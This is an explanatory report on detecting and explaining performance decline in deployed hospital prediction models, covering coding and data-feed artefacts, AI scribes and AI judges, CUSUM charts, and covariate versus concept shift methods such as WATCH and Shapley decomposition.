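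Earlier studies had also found that readmissions fell more at the penalised hospitals, and for the penalised conditions, than elsewhere. But those groups started with higher rates. A fall from 20% to 18% is larger in percentage points than a fall from 10% to 9%, though both rates fall by a tenth. After Ody and colleagues allowed for this as well, they could no longer distinguish the falls in the penalised groups from those in the others. They conclude that the programme either had no effect or reduced readmissions throughout the system by about half as much as people had thought.

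Here the recording change made care look better than it was. A software update that cut the number of diagnoses reaching the claim would make care look worse. In the example above, a predicted rate of 19% instead of 20% would raise the adjusted rate to 21.1%.

### A changed code that silences an alert

A recording change can also do real damage, because alerts rely on the same codes. Wright and colleagues traced one such case at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, often disturbs the thyroid, so the hospital's software suggested a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009 someone changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099, but the alert was still set to check for 40.

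The alerts declined slowly because patients already on amiodarone kept the old code and continued to trigger them. New patients got the new code, but they wouldn't have triggered an alert in their first year anyway. The number of alerts began to fall only after that year, as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them.

The fault lasted until February 2013, when one of the researchers happened to demonstrate the alert to colleagues and it did not appear. The hospital fixed the fault the next day. Wright and colleagues estimate from the alert's normal pattern that it should have fired 33,293 times during the fault, but it fired 23,519 times, 29% fewer. They did not measure how many patients missed a test or were harmed.

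The researchers then plotted the daily count of all 201 active alerts and found another failure. An alert for lead testing in two-year-olds had not fired for 850 days, while the matching alerts for children aged one, three and four kept firing normally. Someone had apparently added conditions about sex and smoking to the wrong rule and left them blank, so no child could satisfy them. The hospital's log of rule changes had no entry for this and a separate automatic log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

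Staff complaints are a poor safeguard against this kind of fault. In the accompanying survey of 29 hospital informatics chiefs, 24 had learned of malfunctions from users, but users mostly report alerts that appear when they shouldn't. Comparing the number of alerts with the number of eligible patients would have exposed both failures. So would keeping a few test patients on the system whose records should always trigger the alert.

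### Patients

The 107 mildly ill survivors could also drop out of the count if local doctors began treating them at home, with no change in coding rules. The hospital would again record 100 deaths among 893 patients, but its total admissions would fall. After a coding change, total admissions would stay the same because the 107 patients would still be admitted under another diagnosis.

Referrals can also bring in sicker people, and then the extra deaths are real even though the model did not cause them. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 patients are at lower risk and 5% of them die, while 200 are at high risk and 30% of them die, for a total of 100 deaths. A neighbouring hospital closes its intensive care unit, and two years later the high-risk group has grown to 248 and the lower-risk group has shrunk to 752. With the same death rates in each group, 112 patients die, or 11.2%.

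The usual check is *standardisation*, which applies the current death rate in each group to the old mix of patients. Here the result is 10.0%, so the change in mix explains the whole rise. If the model had caused the deaths, the rates within the groups would have gone up, and so would the standardised figure.

Standardisation can only adjust for differences that appear in the record. If patients start arriving a day later in their illness but with the same age and diagnoses, they stay in the same groups but more of them die, which looks like harm from the model. Adjusting for blood results and vital signs on arrival would help, since they reflect how ill a patient is before the model has had time to affect care.

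The COVID-19 pandemic changed both the patients hospitals treated and how their illnesses were coded. Butler and colleagues note that the disease had no diagnosis code until April 2020, and that earlier cases appear in the records as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A hospital tracking pneumonia deaths would therefore have seen them rise in early 2020 without being able to identify COVID-19 as the cause from its codes. Laboratory tests can identify many of the infected patients, though few people had access to a test in the first weeks. Even if infected patients are excluded from the analysis, conditions had changed for everyone else, because wards were full and many people put off coming to hospital.

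The pandemic is also an easy thing to blame. One of the German hospitals that Cabanillas Silva and colleagues studied shows why the dates need checking:

| Sepsis model at the first German hospital | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 1.67% | 1.49% | 1.24% | 1.66% |
| Patients who would trigger an alert | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |

Sepsis was as common in 2021 as in 2018, but the model would have flagged nearly 50% more patients. Even if it had caught every case, at most 14% of the patients it flagged in 2018 and 10% in 2021 would have had sepsis. The rise in alerts started in 2019, but someone who looked only at the last two years might have attributed it to COVID-19. The model's AUC hardly moved, so a hospital that monitored only AUC would have missed the change.

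The researchers think the alerts probably increased because patients' records were getting longer, which gave the model more to react to. This can't be the whole explanation, because records also grew longer at the other hospital, where sepsis alerts stayed at about 12.8%.

### Workflow

Staffing is one of the hardest confounders to separate from a model's effect because it can alter both patients' care and the model's input data. A ward that loses nurses may measure vital signs less often, leaving the model with older readings. Butler and colleagues note that scores on the Glasgow coma scale, which measures consciousness, can differ for the same patient depending on who does the assessment. If experienced nurses leave, the scores may therefore change even when patients' level of consciousness has not.

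The hospital can start by grouping deaths by shift and comparing them with the staff rosters. Suppose half the sepsis patients arrive at night. If mortality rises from 10.0% to 12.4% among these patients but stays at 10.0% among daytime arrivals, the overall rate is 11.2%. This pattern fits a shortage of nurses at night, but it doesn't rule out the model as a cause, because tired staff on an understaffed night shift may rely on it most. The hospital would also want to check whether patients with conditions the model doesn't cover did worse on the same nights.

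**Test ordering** affects which patients are counted as ill. Lactate builds up in the blood in severe sepsis and is a standard sign of the condition. US hospitals tested for it increasingly often during the period Rhee and colleagues studied, so they decided in advance to leave it out of their main analysis of trends. When they included it, the incidence of sepsis appeared to rise by 3.5% a year instead of 0.6%, and mortality appeared to fall by 5.0% a year instead of 3.3%. More testing had probably identified patients who were less ill.

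A sepsis alert that prompts staff to measure lactate would add mild cases to the record and make mortality look lower. If staff later began to ignore the alert, they would order fewer tests and record fewer mild cases, and mortality would seem to rise. This could explain part of a slow worsening after deployment. The hospital can check by plotting the share of patients who get the test and by recalculating mortality under a definition of sepsis that doesn't use lactate.

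A change in testing can also undermine standardisation. Butler and colleagues mention the "Will Rogers" phenomenon, in which a more sensitive test moves patients from one disease stage to another without changing anyone's health. Suppose a hospital uses such a test to class 700 patients as mild, of whom 30 die, and 300 as severe, of whom 70 die. When it stops using the test, 100 borderline patients, 10 of whom die, move from the severe group to the mild one. The death rate then rises from 4.3% to 5% in the mild group and from 23.3% to 30% in the severe group, although total deaths remain at 100.

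| | Mild group | Severe group | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the test | 30 of 700 (4.3%) | 70 of 300 (23.3%) | 100 of 1,000 (10.0%) |
| Without the test | 40 of 800 (5.0%) | 60 of 200 (30.0%) | 100 of 1,000 (10.0%) |

Mortality rises in both groups even though the same 100 people die. Standardising the new rates to the old mix of patients would give a mortality rate of 12.5%, an apparent rise of 2.5 points when overall mortality has not changed. An analyst who adjusts for severity should therefore also check the unadjusted total.

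**Discharge practice** affects any outcome that hospitals count only until the patient leaves. In the clinical data in Rhee and colleagues, fewer sepsis patients died in hospital each year, but the number leaving for a hospice grew by 6.3% a year. The two counted together showed no statistically significant improvement. A hospital that began sending fewer patients to hospices would see more deaths on its own wards. Counting deaths within 30 days wherever they occur, as in the worked case, avoids the problem if the hospital can find out about deaths at home.

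**Data feeds** can weaken a model even when the patients and staff stay the same. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured this at the University of Michigan's hospital, using a model that predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea and often spreads in hospitals. The researchers ran the model every day for nearly a year without showing anyone the scores, so clinicians could not act on them and the feedback described in the previous section could not distort the results.

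Like most such models, this one was trained on a research database, which receives data up to a week late, after cleaning and correction. In daily use it ran on a live feed with a delay of less than eight hours. The researchers later extracted the same patients' data from the research database and scored them again, which let them separate the effect of the passing year from that of the data source.

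| Patients | Data source | AUC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21 | Research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21 | Live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The model's AUC in live use was 0.011 lower than its AUC on research data from the year before. With the data source held constant, the AUC rose by 0.005 between the two years. With the patients held constant, switching to the live feed lowered it by 0.016. On these figures, the feed accounts for more than the whole drop. But the drop is small enough to be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.033 to 0.056), and the effect of the feed was not statistically significant either.

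The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened (1 for an infection, 0 for none). It worsened by 0.025 (the scores in the table are rounded), and about 0.023 of that came with the change of year. The feed therefore caused a small loss in how well the model ranked patients, if that loss was real at all, and the passage of time caused a clearer loss in the accuracy of its predicted risks.

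Ötles and colleagues also found specific faults. The live system failed to run on 10 of 356 days, and a problem with the admissions feed delayed some data from mid-December to February. For 46 patients' stays, the two data sources produced very different scores, and 41 of these stays included many days when the live system was down. Differences in medication histories had the largest effect. Halfway through the study, replacing the live histories with those from the research database raised the AUC from 0.769 to 0.787.

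If an investigator reruns a deployed model on the research database, the data will include late entries and corrections that were missing when the model first ran, so the model may look better than it did to the staff who used it. The hospital needs to keep the inputs and scores as they were at the time.

### Models that write or grade the record

In all these cases, a change in recording only coincides with the use of a model, but a generative model can cause such a change. *AI scribes* draft the doctor's note from the audio of a consultation, and the note supports the diagnoses and charges on the bill.

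Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, followed 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, of whom 698 adopted an AI scribe. They measured billing in relative value units, the units of work US insurers use to price doctors' services. Adopters billed 0.04 more units per visit and 1.81 more per week than colleagues who had not adopted a scribe. Part of the weekly increase came from seeing 0.8 more patients. Physicians chose whether and when to start, so adopters may have differed in other ways. The researchers could not tell whether the higher billing reflected more care, more accurate coding or inflated coding.

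Evidence on diagnoses is more striking but weaker. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite a study at Texas Oncology in which documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit with a scribe. They also cite a figure that the scribe's vendor published for Riverside Health in Virginia, where doctors recorded 14% more of the diagnoses that raise insurers' estimates of a patient's risk. As Dai and colleagues say, many of the added diagnoses may be correct ones that busy doctors used to leave out.

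The diagnoses a scribe adds can change adjusted mortality even when they are correct. Suppose mortality at a hospital with scribes rises from 10.0% to 10.5%, and the extra diagnoses raise its predicted mortality from 10.0% to 11.0%. Its adjusted mortality is then 10.0% × 10.5 ÷ 11.0, or 9.5%, so a real worsening looks like an improvement. The error can go the other way for outcomes that doctors record as diagnoses, such as delirium or a fall at home, because a scribe that notes more of them makes patients appear to be doing worse.

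Comparing this hospital with one that has no scribes removes the effect of changes at both hospitals, such as Medicare's longer claim form, but not the scribes' own effect on coding. Coding may also shift again as insurers respond. In October 2025 Cigna began to downgrade many claims for complex visits by one level unless the notes clearly justified the charge, so patients could appear healthier in the data to a researcher who uses paid claims to judge how ill they are.

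A safer analysis uses outcomes that don't depend on the scribe's notes, such as deaths and laboratory results, and adjusts for risk with information from before the scribe was introduced. Dai and colleagues suggest auditing random visits by comparing the recording with the signed note. These audits would show whether the added diagnoses came up in the conversation, but not whether the old notes had missed them.

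Hospitals are also starting to use language models to grade text that other models produce, because clinicians cannot read it all. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) calls such a grader an AI judge and warns that it can drift too. When a vendor updates the underlying model, the hospital has a new judge even if the product's name stays the same. Rewording the judge's instructions can also change its results substantially. The paper cites an audit of three commercial scribes in which changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

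If a hospital used a judge to count missed diagnoses, a modest improvement in the judge would be enough to look like harm. Suppose doctors consistently miss 50 diagnoses per 1,000 patients. A judge that detects 60% of them counts 30. After an update raises detection to 80%, it counts 40, so the recorded rate rises by a third because of better detection.

Judges can also hide harm by missing omissions. In another study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, judges did little better than chance at noticing when a fact had been removed from a note. If a scribe started leaving out instructions about when to seek emergency care, its scores might not change.

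To check whether the judge has changed, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that hospitals regularly have it re-score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled. Those labels stay the same, so any change in the scores comes from the judge. Scores on old cases don't measure how well the judge handles today's patients, so clinicians also need to review a random sample of new cases without seeing the judge's scores.

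### Traces and checks

| Change | Trace in the data | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter definition or coding rule | Fewer recorded cases, but the same deaths and total admissions | Apply one clinical definition to every year |
| More or fewer diagnoses per patient | Predicted risk moves while the raw outcome rate does not | Use the same number of codes throughout; compare raw and adjusted rates |
| Mild patients treated elsewhere | Fewer cases and fewer total admissions, with the same deaths | Count deaths and admissions separately |
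| Sicker patients referred | Larger high-risk groups, with steady death rates inside each group | Standardise to the old mix, using age and test results on arrival |
| New disease without a code | A rise in similar diagnoses | Identify cases by laboratory test |
| More or less testing | The share of patients tested changes, and mild cases appear or vanish | Recalculate with a definition that omits the test |
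| Different discharge practice | Deaths move between the hospital and other places | Count all deaths within a fixed number of days |
| Staff shortage | Worsening on particular shifts, including among patients the model does not cover | Compare shifts with rosters |
| Faulty data feed | Live scores differ from scores recalculated later for the same patients | Keep live inputs and scores; re-score from stored data |
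| Changed internal code | Fewer alerts, but as many eligible patients | Compare alerts with the expected number; keep test patients on the system |
| AI scribe | More diagnoses per visit, only among clinicians who use it | Use outcomes and risk factors the scribe cannot write; compare notes with recordings |
| Updated AI judge | Different scores for the same old cases | Re-score a fixed set; have clinicians review a random sample of new cases |

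## Detecting a slow decline and dividing it among its sources

The checks in the table above help once somebody knows that outcomes have worsened. When no single month looks unusual, as at the sepsis hospital, staff need a rule that combines weak evidence from many months without raising false alarms.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

The hospital expects 100 deaths a month among its 1,000 sepsis patients, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. An ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm at roughly 116 deaths. The 5% is the chance of a false alarm in a single test on a sample whose size the analyst fixed in advance. If the hospital tests every month and mortality never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 24 months is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that testing a stable model every day at this level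 will almost certainly produce false alarms within a year.

The hospital could make each test stricter. To keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5% over 24 months, it would have to wait for a month with about 128 deaths. But even in month 24, when it should expect 112 deaths, the chance of seeing 128 or more is only about 6%. Over the two years, the stricter test has roughly a 40% chance of detecting the rise in deaths.

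*Sequential monitoring* means testing for a change repeatedly as data arrive, while controlling the false-alarm rate across all the tests. Judging each month separately works poorly because it ignores the data from earlier months. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the statistical theory, explains that using past observations helps most when the change is small.

### A CUSUM chart step by step

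The best-known of these methods is the *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart. Its simplest form, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives it, is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k),

where xₜ is this month's count, μ₀ the expected count and k an allowance for chance variation. The analyst raises an alarm when S exceeds a control limit h. Common choices are half a standard deviation for k and four standard deviations for h, which here means about 5 and 38 deaths.

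Each month, the analyst subtracts 105 (the expected 100 plus the allowance of 5) from the number of deaths and adds the result to the running sum. If the sum falls below zero, the analyst resets it to zero. While mortality stays at 10.0%, the sum tends to shrink by five a month, so the effect of one bad month soon disappears. With these settings, a hospital whose mortality never changed would go roughly 30 years, on average, before a false alarm.

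Here is an invented run from the second year of the worked case, starting with the sum at zero:

| Month | Deaths | Deaths minus 105 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 108 | +3 | 3 |
| 14 | 99 | −6 | 0 |
| 15 | 115 | +10 | 10 |
| 16 | 104 | −1 | 9 |
| 17 | 112 | +7 | 16 |
| 18 | 103 | −2 | 14 |
| 19 | 115 | +10 | 24 |
| 20 | 109 | +4 | 28 |
| 21 | 108 | +3 | 31 |
| 22 | 114 | +9 | 40 (alarm) |

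No month reaches 116 deaths, so even the lax monthly test would have stayed silent.

The alarm comes later when mortality rises gradually than when it jumps. Without chance variation, if mortality jumps to 11.2% in the first month and stays there, the sum grows by seven a month and passes 38 in month 6, after 72 extra deaths. If mortality rises by 0.05 percentage points a month, the sum stays at zero for the first ten months because the monthly excess is no larger than the allowance. It passes 38 in month 22, after more than 125 extra deaths. In real data, a chance run of bad months would often trigger the alarm somewhat earlier.

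A slow change is also hard to date. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) describes a chart for surgeons that marks the period between the last time the sum was at zero and the alarm, and counts the excess events within it. In the run above, that period covers months 15 to 22, with 880 deaths against 800 expected, but the worsening began in month 1. An investigator who looked for a cause around month 15 might blame an unrelated software update from that month.

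The choice of expected value matters too. In the fading-benefit history from the first section, mortality was 12.0% before deployment, fell to 10.0% and then climbed to 11.2%. If the hospital uses the pre-deployment rate of 120 deaths a month, its sum will stay near zero while the model's benefit shrinks from 20 lives a month to eight. A chart based on the rate just after deployment, 100 deaths a month, would detect the decline. In the constant-harm history, the hospital needs the pre-deployment rate, which was 9.0%. A chart based on that rate would raise an alarm within about six months, whereas a baseline measured after deployment would already include the ten deaths a month that the model causes. The hospital can cover both cases by running one chart against each baseline.

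### Adjusting for each patient's risk

A *risk-adjusted* CUSUM allows for a sicker mix of patients by scoring each patient against their own predicted risk. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, give the scores as

log[1 ÷ (1 − p + Rp)] if the patient survives, and log[R ÷ (1 − p + Rp)] if the patient dies,

where p is the patient's predicted risk of death and R is the increase in the odds of death that the chart is meant to detect. The odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. A common choice is R = 2, which gives these scores:

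| Predicted risk | If the patient survives | If the patient dies |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.02 | +0.67 |
| 10% | −0.10 | +0.60 |
| 50% | −0.41 | +0.29 |

The death of a patient with a 2% risk adds more than twice as much to the sum as the death of a patient with a 50% risk. As before, the sum never falls below zero. For a surgeon whose patients all have a 10% risk, Steiner and Woodall set the control limit at 3.4, and six deaths in a row are enough to exceed it.

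That zero floor makes the CUSUM better than a simpler display that adds up observed minus expected deaths. On the simpler display, a surgeon's good record pushes the total below zero, and a later run of deaths has to cancel that out before anyone notices. When Steiner and Woodall simulated six consecutive deaths shortly before the 100th patient, every CUSUM was over its limit at patient 100, but only 32% of the simpler displays were.

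Small increases are much harder to detect. In another simulation, mortality rose from 10% to 12.5% after patient 100, but by patient 200 only 12% of the CUSUMs were above the limit. One reason is that the chart was designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, which would raise mortality to about 18%. With R = 2 and a predicted risk of 10%, the average score is positive only if mortality exceeds 13.8%. At 11.2%, the final level in the worked case, the sum would still tend to fall. A hospital that fears a slow decline therefore needs a smaller R. However, redesigning the surgeons' chart for a rise to 12.5% increased detection only to 15%, because a hundred patients after the change are too few.

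A hospital also can't reuse a control limit set for one surgeon. Steiner and Woodall's charts give a false alarm about once every 1,300 patients, which might be several years' work for one surgeon but is less than six weeks of admissions at the sepsis hospital. The coding changes described earlier affect this chart too. If staff list more diagnoses for the same patients, p goes up and each death counts for less.

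### Monitoring a model's accuracy

A hospital can use the same kind of chart to track a model's accuracy, but staff who act on a prediction can change its outcome, as described earlier. Feng and colleagues simulated a readmission model to find out which charts work best under this feedback. After seeing the predicted risk, a clinician either books a follow-up appointment within five days or sends the patient home without one. At patient 500, the true risks suddenly change by 10 or 20 percentage points, for all patients or for a subgroup, and under only one of the two options. These variations produce 12 scenarios.

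The researchers compared three things that a hospital might monitor:

1. **Average accuracy.** The model's PPV and its *negative predictive value* (NPV), the share of unflagged patients who do not have the outcome, stay above set levels.
2. **Accuracy in chosen subgroups.** PPV and NPV stay above set levels in each group.
3. **Overconfidence.** Predicted risks are not more extreme than the true risks for any kind of patient. This is the strictest criterion, since a model can fail it for a small group while its averages look fine.

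The researchers tested each criterion on two kinds of data. In the observational data, clinicians followed the model's advice closely. In the randomised data, patients received randomly assigned treatments, with odds favouring the model's advice. They set the control limits to allow a 10% chance of at least one false alarm over 4,000 patients.

A chart that ignored the effect of treatment performed erratically. It detected the change fastest of all when the risks changed for everyone, partly because PPV had already fallen as soon as clinicians began to act on the model's advice, but it was among the slowest in other scenarios.

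Of the charts that adjusted for treatment, those checking for overconfidence were consistently the most powerful, especially when the change was small or affected few patients. Unlike the charts for average and subgroup accuracy, they don't need inverse probability weighting, which becomes unstable when nearly everyone gets the same treatment. But their alarms are harder to interpret, because an alarm can mean that the model has decayed or that it was never well calibrated for some group. On observational data, these charts still require the record to contain everything that affects both treatment and outcome.

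Randomising treatment helped only in some scenarios. It sped up detection when the risks changed for patients who got an appointment, because randomisation gave appointments to more people. But it slowed detection when the risks changed for patients sent home without one, because clinicians sent more patients home when they chose the treatment themselves. It made little difference for the overconfidence charts.

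Feng and colleagues draw these conclusions from sudden changes. Their appendix plots the same comparison for a gradual change but doesn't quantify the delay. Farran quantifies this delay in a test of a new monitor called PITMonitor, which works like a gambler betting that the model's calibration has changed. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets on where the next outcome will fall within the model's predicted range, compared with earlier outcomes. If nothing has changed, the game is fair, and the chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most one in 20. Raising an alarm at 20 dollars therefore keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% or less, however long the hospital monitors the model.

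Farran ran the monitor on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with a change after 2,500 observations. On average, the alarm came 77 observations after a sudden change and 189 after one that phased in over 500 observations. When the change began in a small region of the data and spread in three steps, the delay was 1,919. The monitor's estimate of when the change began was off by about one observation for the sudden change and by 1,839 for the spreading one, because it tends to identify the strongest phase and miss the onset. Slow changes also weaken the monitor's evidence because it adds new outcomes to the old ones it uses for comparison, which gradually makes the changed pattern look normal.

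An established detector, ADWIN, was faster in all three tests, with delays of 27, 27 and 115 observations, and raised fewer false alarms. But it has no guarantee for indefinite use, so its false-alarm rate may not hold in a longer run. PITMonitor's guarantee holds only if outcomes don't fluctuate for other reasons, such as the season. PITMonitor also reacts to any change in calibration, so an alarm may mean that the model has improved.

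All these monitors have to wait for outcomes. Thirty-day mortality takes at least 30 days to measure, and a cancer diagnosis can take far longer. The model's inputs are available immediately, but monitoring them alone can't reveal a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), that relation was changing, and a classifier's PPV fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while monitors on its 22 inputs gave no reliable warning.

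### Dividing a drop in accuracy between inputs and outcomes

Once a drop in accuracy is established, the next step is to find out what kind of change produced it. In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but patients with the same inputs keep the same chance of the outcome. This can happen when a model trained on elderly patients is used on younger ones. In *concept shift*, the chance of the outcome changes for patients with the same inputs, as when new guidelines assign the same patient a different diagnosis. Both examples come from *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025).

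Either kind of shift may leave a model's accuracy intact. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that hospitals should test separately for shifts and for lost accuracy.

If both shifts happen together, it is not obvious how much of the damage each has done. Suppose a model makes errors for 5% of patients under 65 and 20% of patients over 65. At first, 20% of patients are over 65. Two years later 40% are, and a change in how the disease presents has raised the error rate in this group to 30%. The overall error rate has gone from 8% to 15%. The analyst can work out what it would have been if only one of the two things had changed:

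| Patient mix | Link from inputs to outcome | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 8% |
| New | Original | 11% |
| Original | New | 10% |
| New | New | 15% |

The new patient mix alone adds three points and the new link alone adds two. The other two of the seven points arise because the model got worse for the group that grew.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) divides the total using *Shapley values*, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among the players who produced it. Each change's share is the average of what it adds across every possible order of introducing the changes. The patient mix adds three points if it changes first (8% to 11%) and five if it changes second (10% to 15%), so its share is four points. The link adds two points if it changes first and four if it changes second, so its share is three. The shares now add up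 to the full seven points.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses a different convention, always changing the inputs first and then looking for subgroups in which accuracy has fallen badly. On these figures it would attribute three points to the patient mix and four to the link, which reverses which cause is larger. Neither method is mistaken, because the two extra points come from both changes acting together and the data don't determine how to split them.

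The method of Zhang and colleagues can handle more than two changes. The analyst draws a causal diagram of the variables, and each variable's dependence on its direct causes is one mechanism that can shift. The method reweights earlier patients to estimate the accuracy under a mixture of old and new mechanisms. In the example, it would give each earlier patient over 65 a weight of 2 and each younger one a weight of 0.75, which turns the original patient mix into the new one.

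Zhang and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts death in intensive care. They trained it on patients from four hospitals in the US Midwest, after removing some of the older ones, and tested it on patients from four hospitals in the South. They therefore knew that age was one cause of the drop in performance. The Brier score worsened by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of that, or 29.5%, to age. When they retrained the model with older patients added, the performance gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This is good evidence that the method found a real problem, but it doesn't show that the other 70% was divided correctly, because nobody knows the true causes of that part. The test also compared two regions, whereas a hospital would compare two periods.

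The results depend on the accuracy of the causal diagram. Zhang and colleagues describe a case where the same loss of accuracy could begin with the inputs or with the outcome, depending on which causes the other. The change begins with the outcome if a disease becomes more common and its symptoms follow, which is called *label shift*, and with the inputs if a risk factor becomes more common and the disease follows. The analyst generally can't learn the direction from observational data and has to know it already. The method also assumes that the record contains every variable in the diagram, that the mechanisms shift independently and that every kind of new patient has some counterpart among the old ones. A later study, *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025), applies the same approach to models that outline structures in medical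 images.

### WATCH: two tests in parallel

Shapley values explain a drop after it has happened. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, try to identify the kind of shift while data are still arriving. They run two monitors based on the same betting principle as Farran's. The first tracks only the inputs, and the second measures how surprising each outcome is given the model's prediction. When the first detects a change in the inputs, the second begins to reweight earlier patients so that they resemble the current ones. A change in patient mix should then no longer trigger the second monitor unless the change is too large for reweighting to handle.

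| Input monitor | Outcome monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | No shift detected |
| Alarm | Quiet | Mild covariate shift, no action needed |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to adjust for |
| Quiet | Alarm | Concept shift |

Prinster and colleagues illustrate these cases with a hypothetical sepsis model that uses only the patient's age. If a few more young adults arrive, the model still predicts well, because its training data included many of them and their risk is easy to predict. If the patients become much older than any in the training data, both monitors should raise an alarm. If a new microbe causes severe illness in children, their outcomes change but the mix of patients' ages stays the same, so only the outcome monitor should raise an alarm.

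In tests on three real datasets with artificial concept shifts, WATCH raised an alarm after an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations. An earlier method that tracks errors directly took 537, 603 and 803. A version of WATCH without the reweighting was just as fast, so the benefit of reweighting is fewer needless alarms and a diagnosis. Prinster and colleagues have since added a necessary assumption that was missing from their theory. It holds for the kind of monitoring they tested, so the correction doesn't affect these results.

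The diagnosis is least reliable for the changes hospitals are most likely to see. If the patient mix and the disease both change, both monitors raise an alarm, and the rule diagnoses only extreme covariate shift. The first monitor could also miss a slow change in inputs whose consequences set off the second, and the rule would then report a concept shift that had not happened.

### Broken data and hidden severity

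Methods from 2026 deal with two causes that the division between covariate and concept shift leaves out. One is faulty data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which customers will cancel. The data suddenly show many customers with no activity. These customers may have stopped listening, in which case more of them will cancel, or a software fault may have replaced their activity counts with zeros, which would leave their behavior unchanged. The model's inputs look the same either way. A hospital would face the same problem if the results of a blood test stopped reaching its sepsis model.

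The researchers created both problems in the streaming data and estimated the model's F1 score, a measure that combines PPV and sensitivity and runs from 0 to 1. They compared a method that assumes customers have changed, a method that assumes the data are faulty, and a guess that the score has not moved at all. The figures are the average errors of each estimate:

| What really happened | Assume customers changed | Assume faulty data | Assume no change in the score |
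|---|---|---|---|
| Customers less active | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Activity counts lost | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Each method works when its assumption is right, but when both problems occurred together, the analyst would have done better to assume that nothing had happened to the score. Leest and colleagues propose recording faults in the data pipeline as they occur, then reproducing both the faults and the change in population on older data with known outcomes. This generally improved the estimates in their experiments, but it only handles faults that the system is set up to record.

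The other cause is a change in something the record doesn't contain. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of unmeasured disease severity. Sicker patients are more likely to be treated and less likely to recover, so a change in severity can change the observed link between treatment and recovery even though the treatment works as well as before.

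These methods can also go wrong when more patients arrive late in their illness, a change that standardisation can miss. Suppose that half the patients with a given set of inputs arrive early and have a 20% risk of death, and half arrive late and have a 40% risk. The model correctly predicts 30% for all of them. If the share arriving late rises to three-quarters, 35% die. Because the inputs have not changed, every method above would classify this as a concept shift, although the disease is the same. If the record included the time since symptoms began, the change would be a covariate shift instead.

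*ShapShift* (2026) uses Shapley values to explain changes in a model's predictions by subgroup. It notes that earlier methods either make assumptions about causes and the form of the shift, or divide the change only coarsely. A more detailed division has to rely on what the analyst already knows.

### What an alarm says about patients' outcomes

These methods detect and explain a change in accuracy or in an outcome rate. Neither an alarm nor a decomposition shows that the model changed what happened to patients.

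The five histories in the first section share the same rise in mortality, so a chart that expects 100 deaths a month would raise its alarm in the same month for each of them, whether the model caused all of the rise or none of it. Risk adjustment could reveal the sicker patients in some of the histories, if the record includes their severity, but it couldn't distinguish a model whose benefit is fading from one whose harm is growing.

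Decompositions of accuracy have a similar problem. In the earlier example of 1,000 flagged patients, PPV fell from 36% to 24% because staff treated more of them. The patients' inputs were the same, so Shapley values for inputs and link would attribute the whole 12-point drop to concept shift, and WATCH would give the same diagnosis. Both results would describe the data correctly but wouldn't show that the drop came from successful treatment. If the analyst included treatment in the causal diagram, Zhang and colleagues' method could attribute the drop to a change in who gets treated. That still wouldn't establish how many of those patients staff would have treated without the model.

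An alarm is a reason to investigate before switching anything off. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest using a CUSUM to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge when they audit its work. They want an alarm to prompt a review of the scribe, the judge, the judge's scoring instructions and the mix of cases. They also warn that disabling a judge that blocks unsafe text may remove a safeguard, so the hospital should first check that its fallback works.

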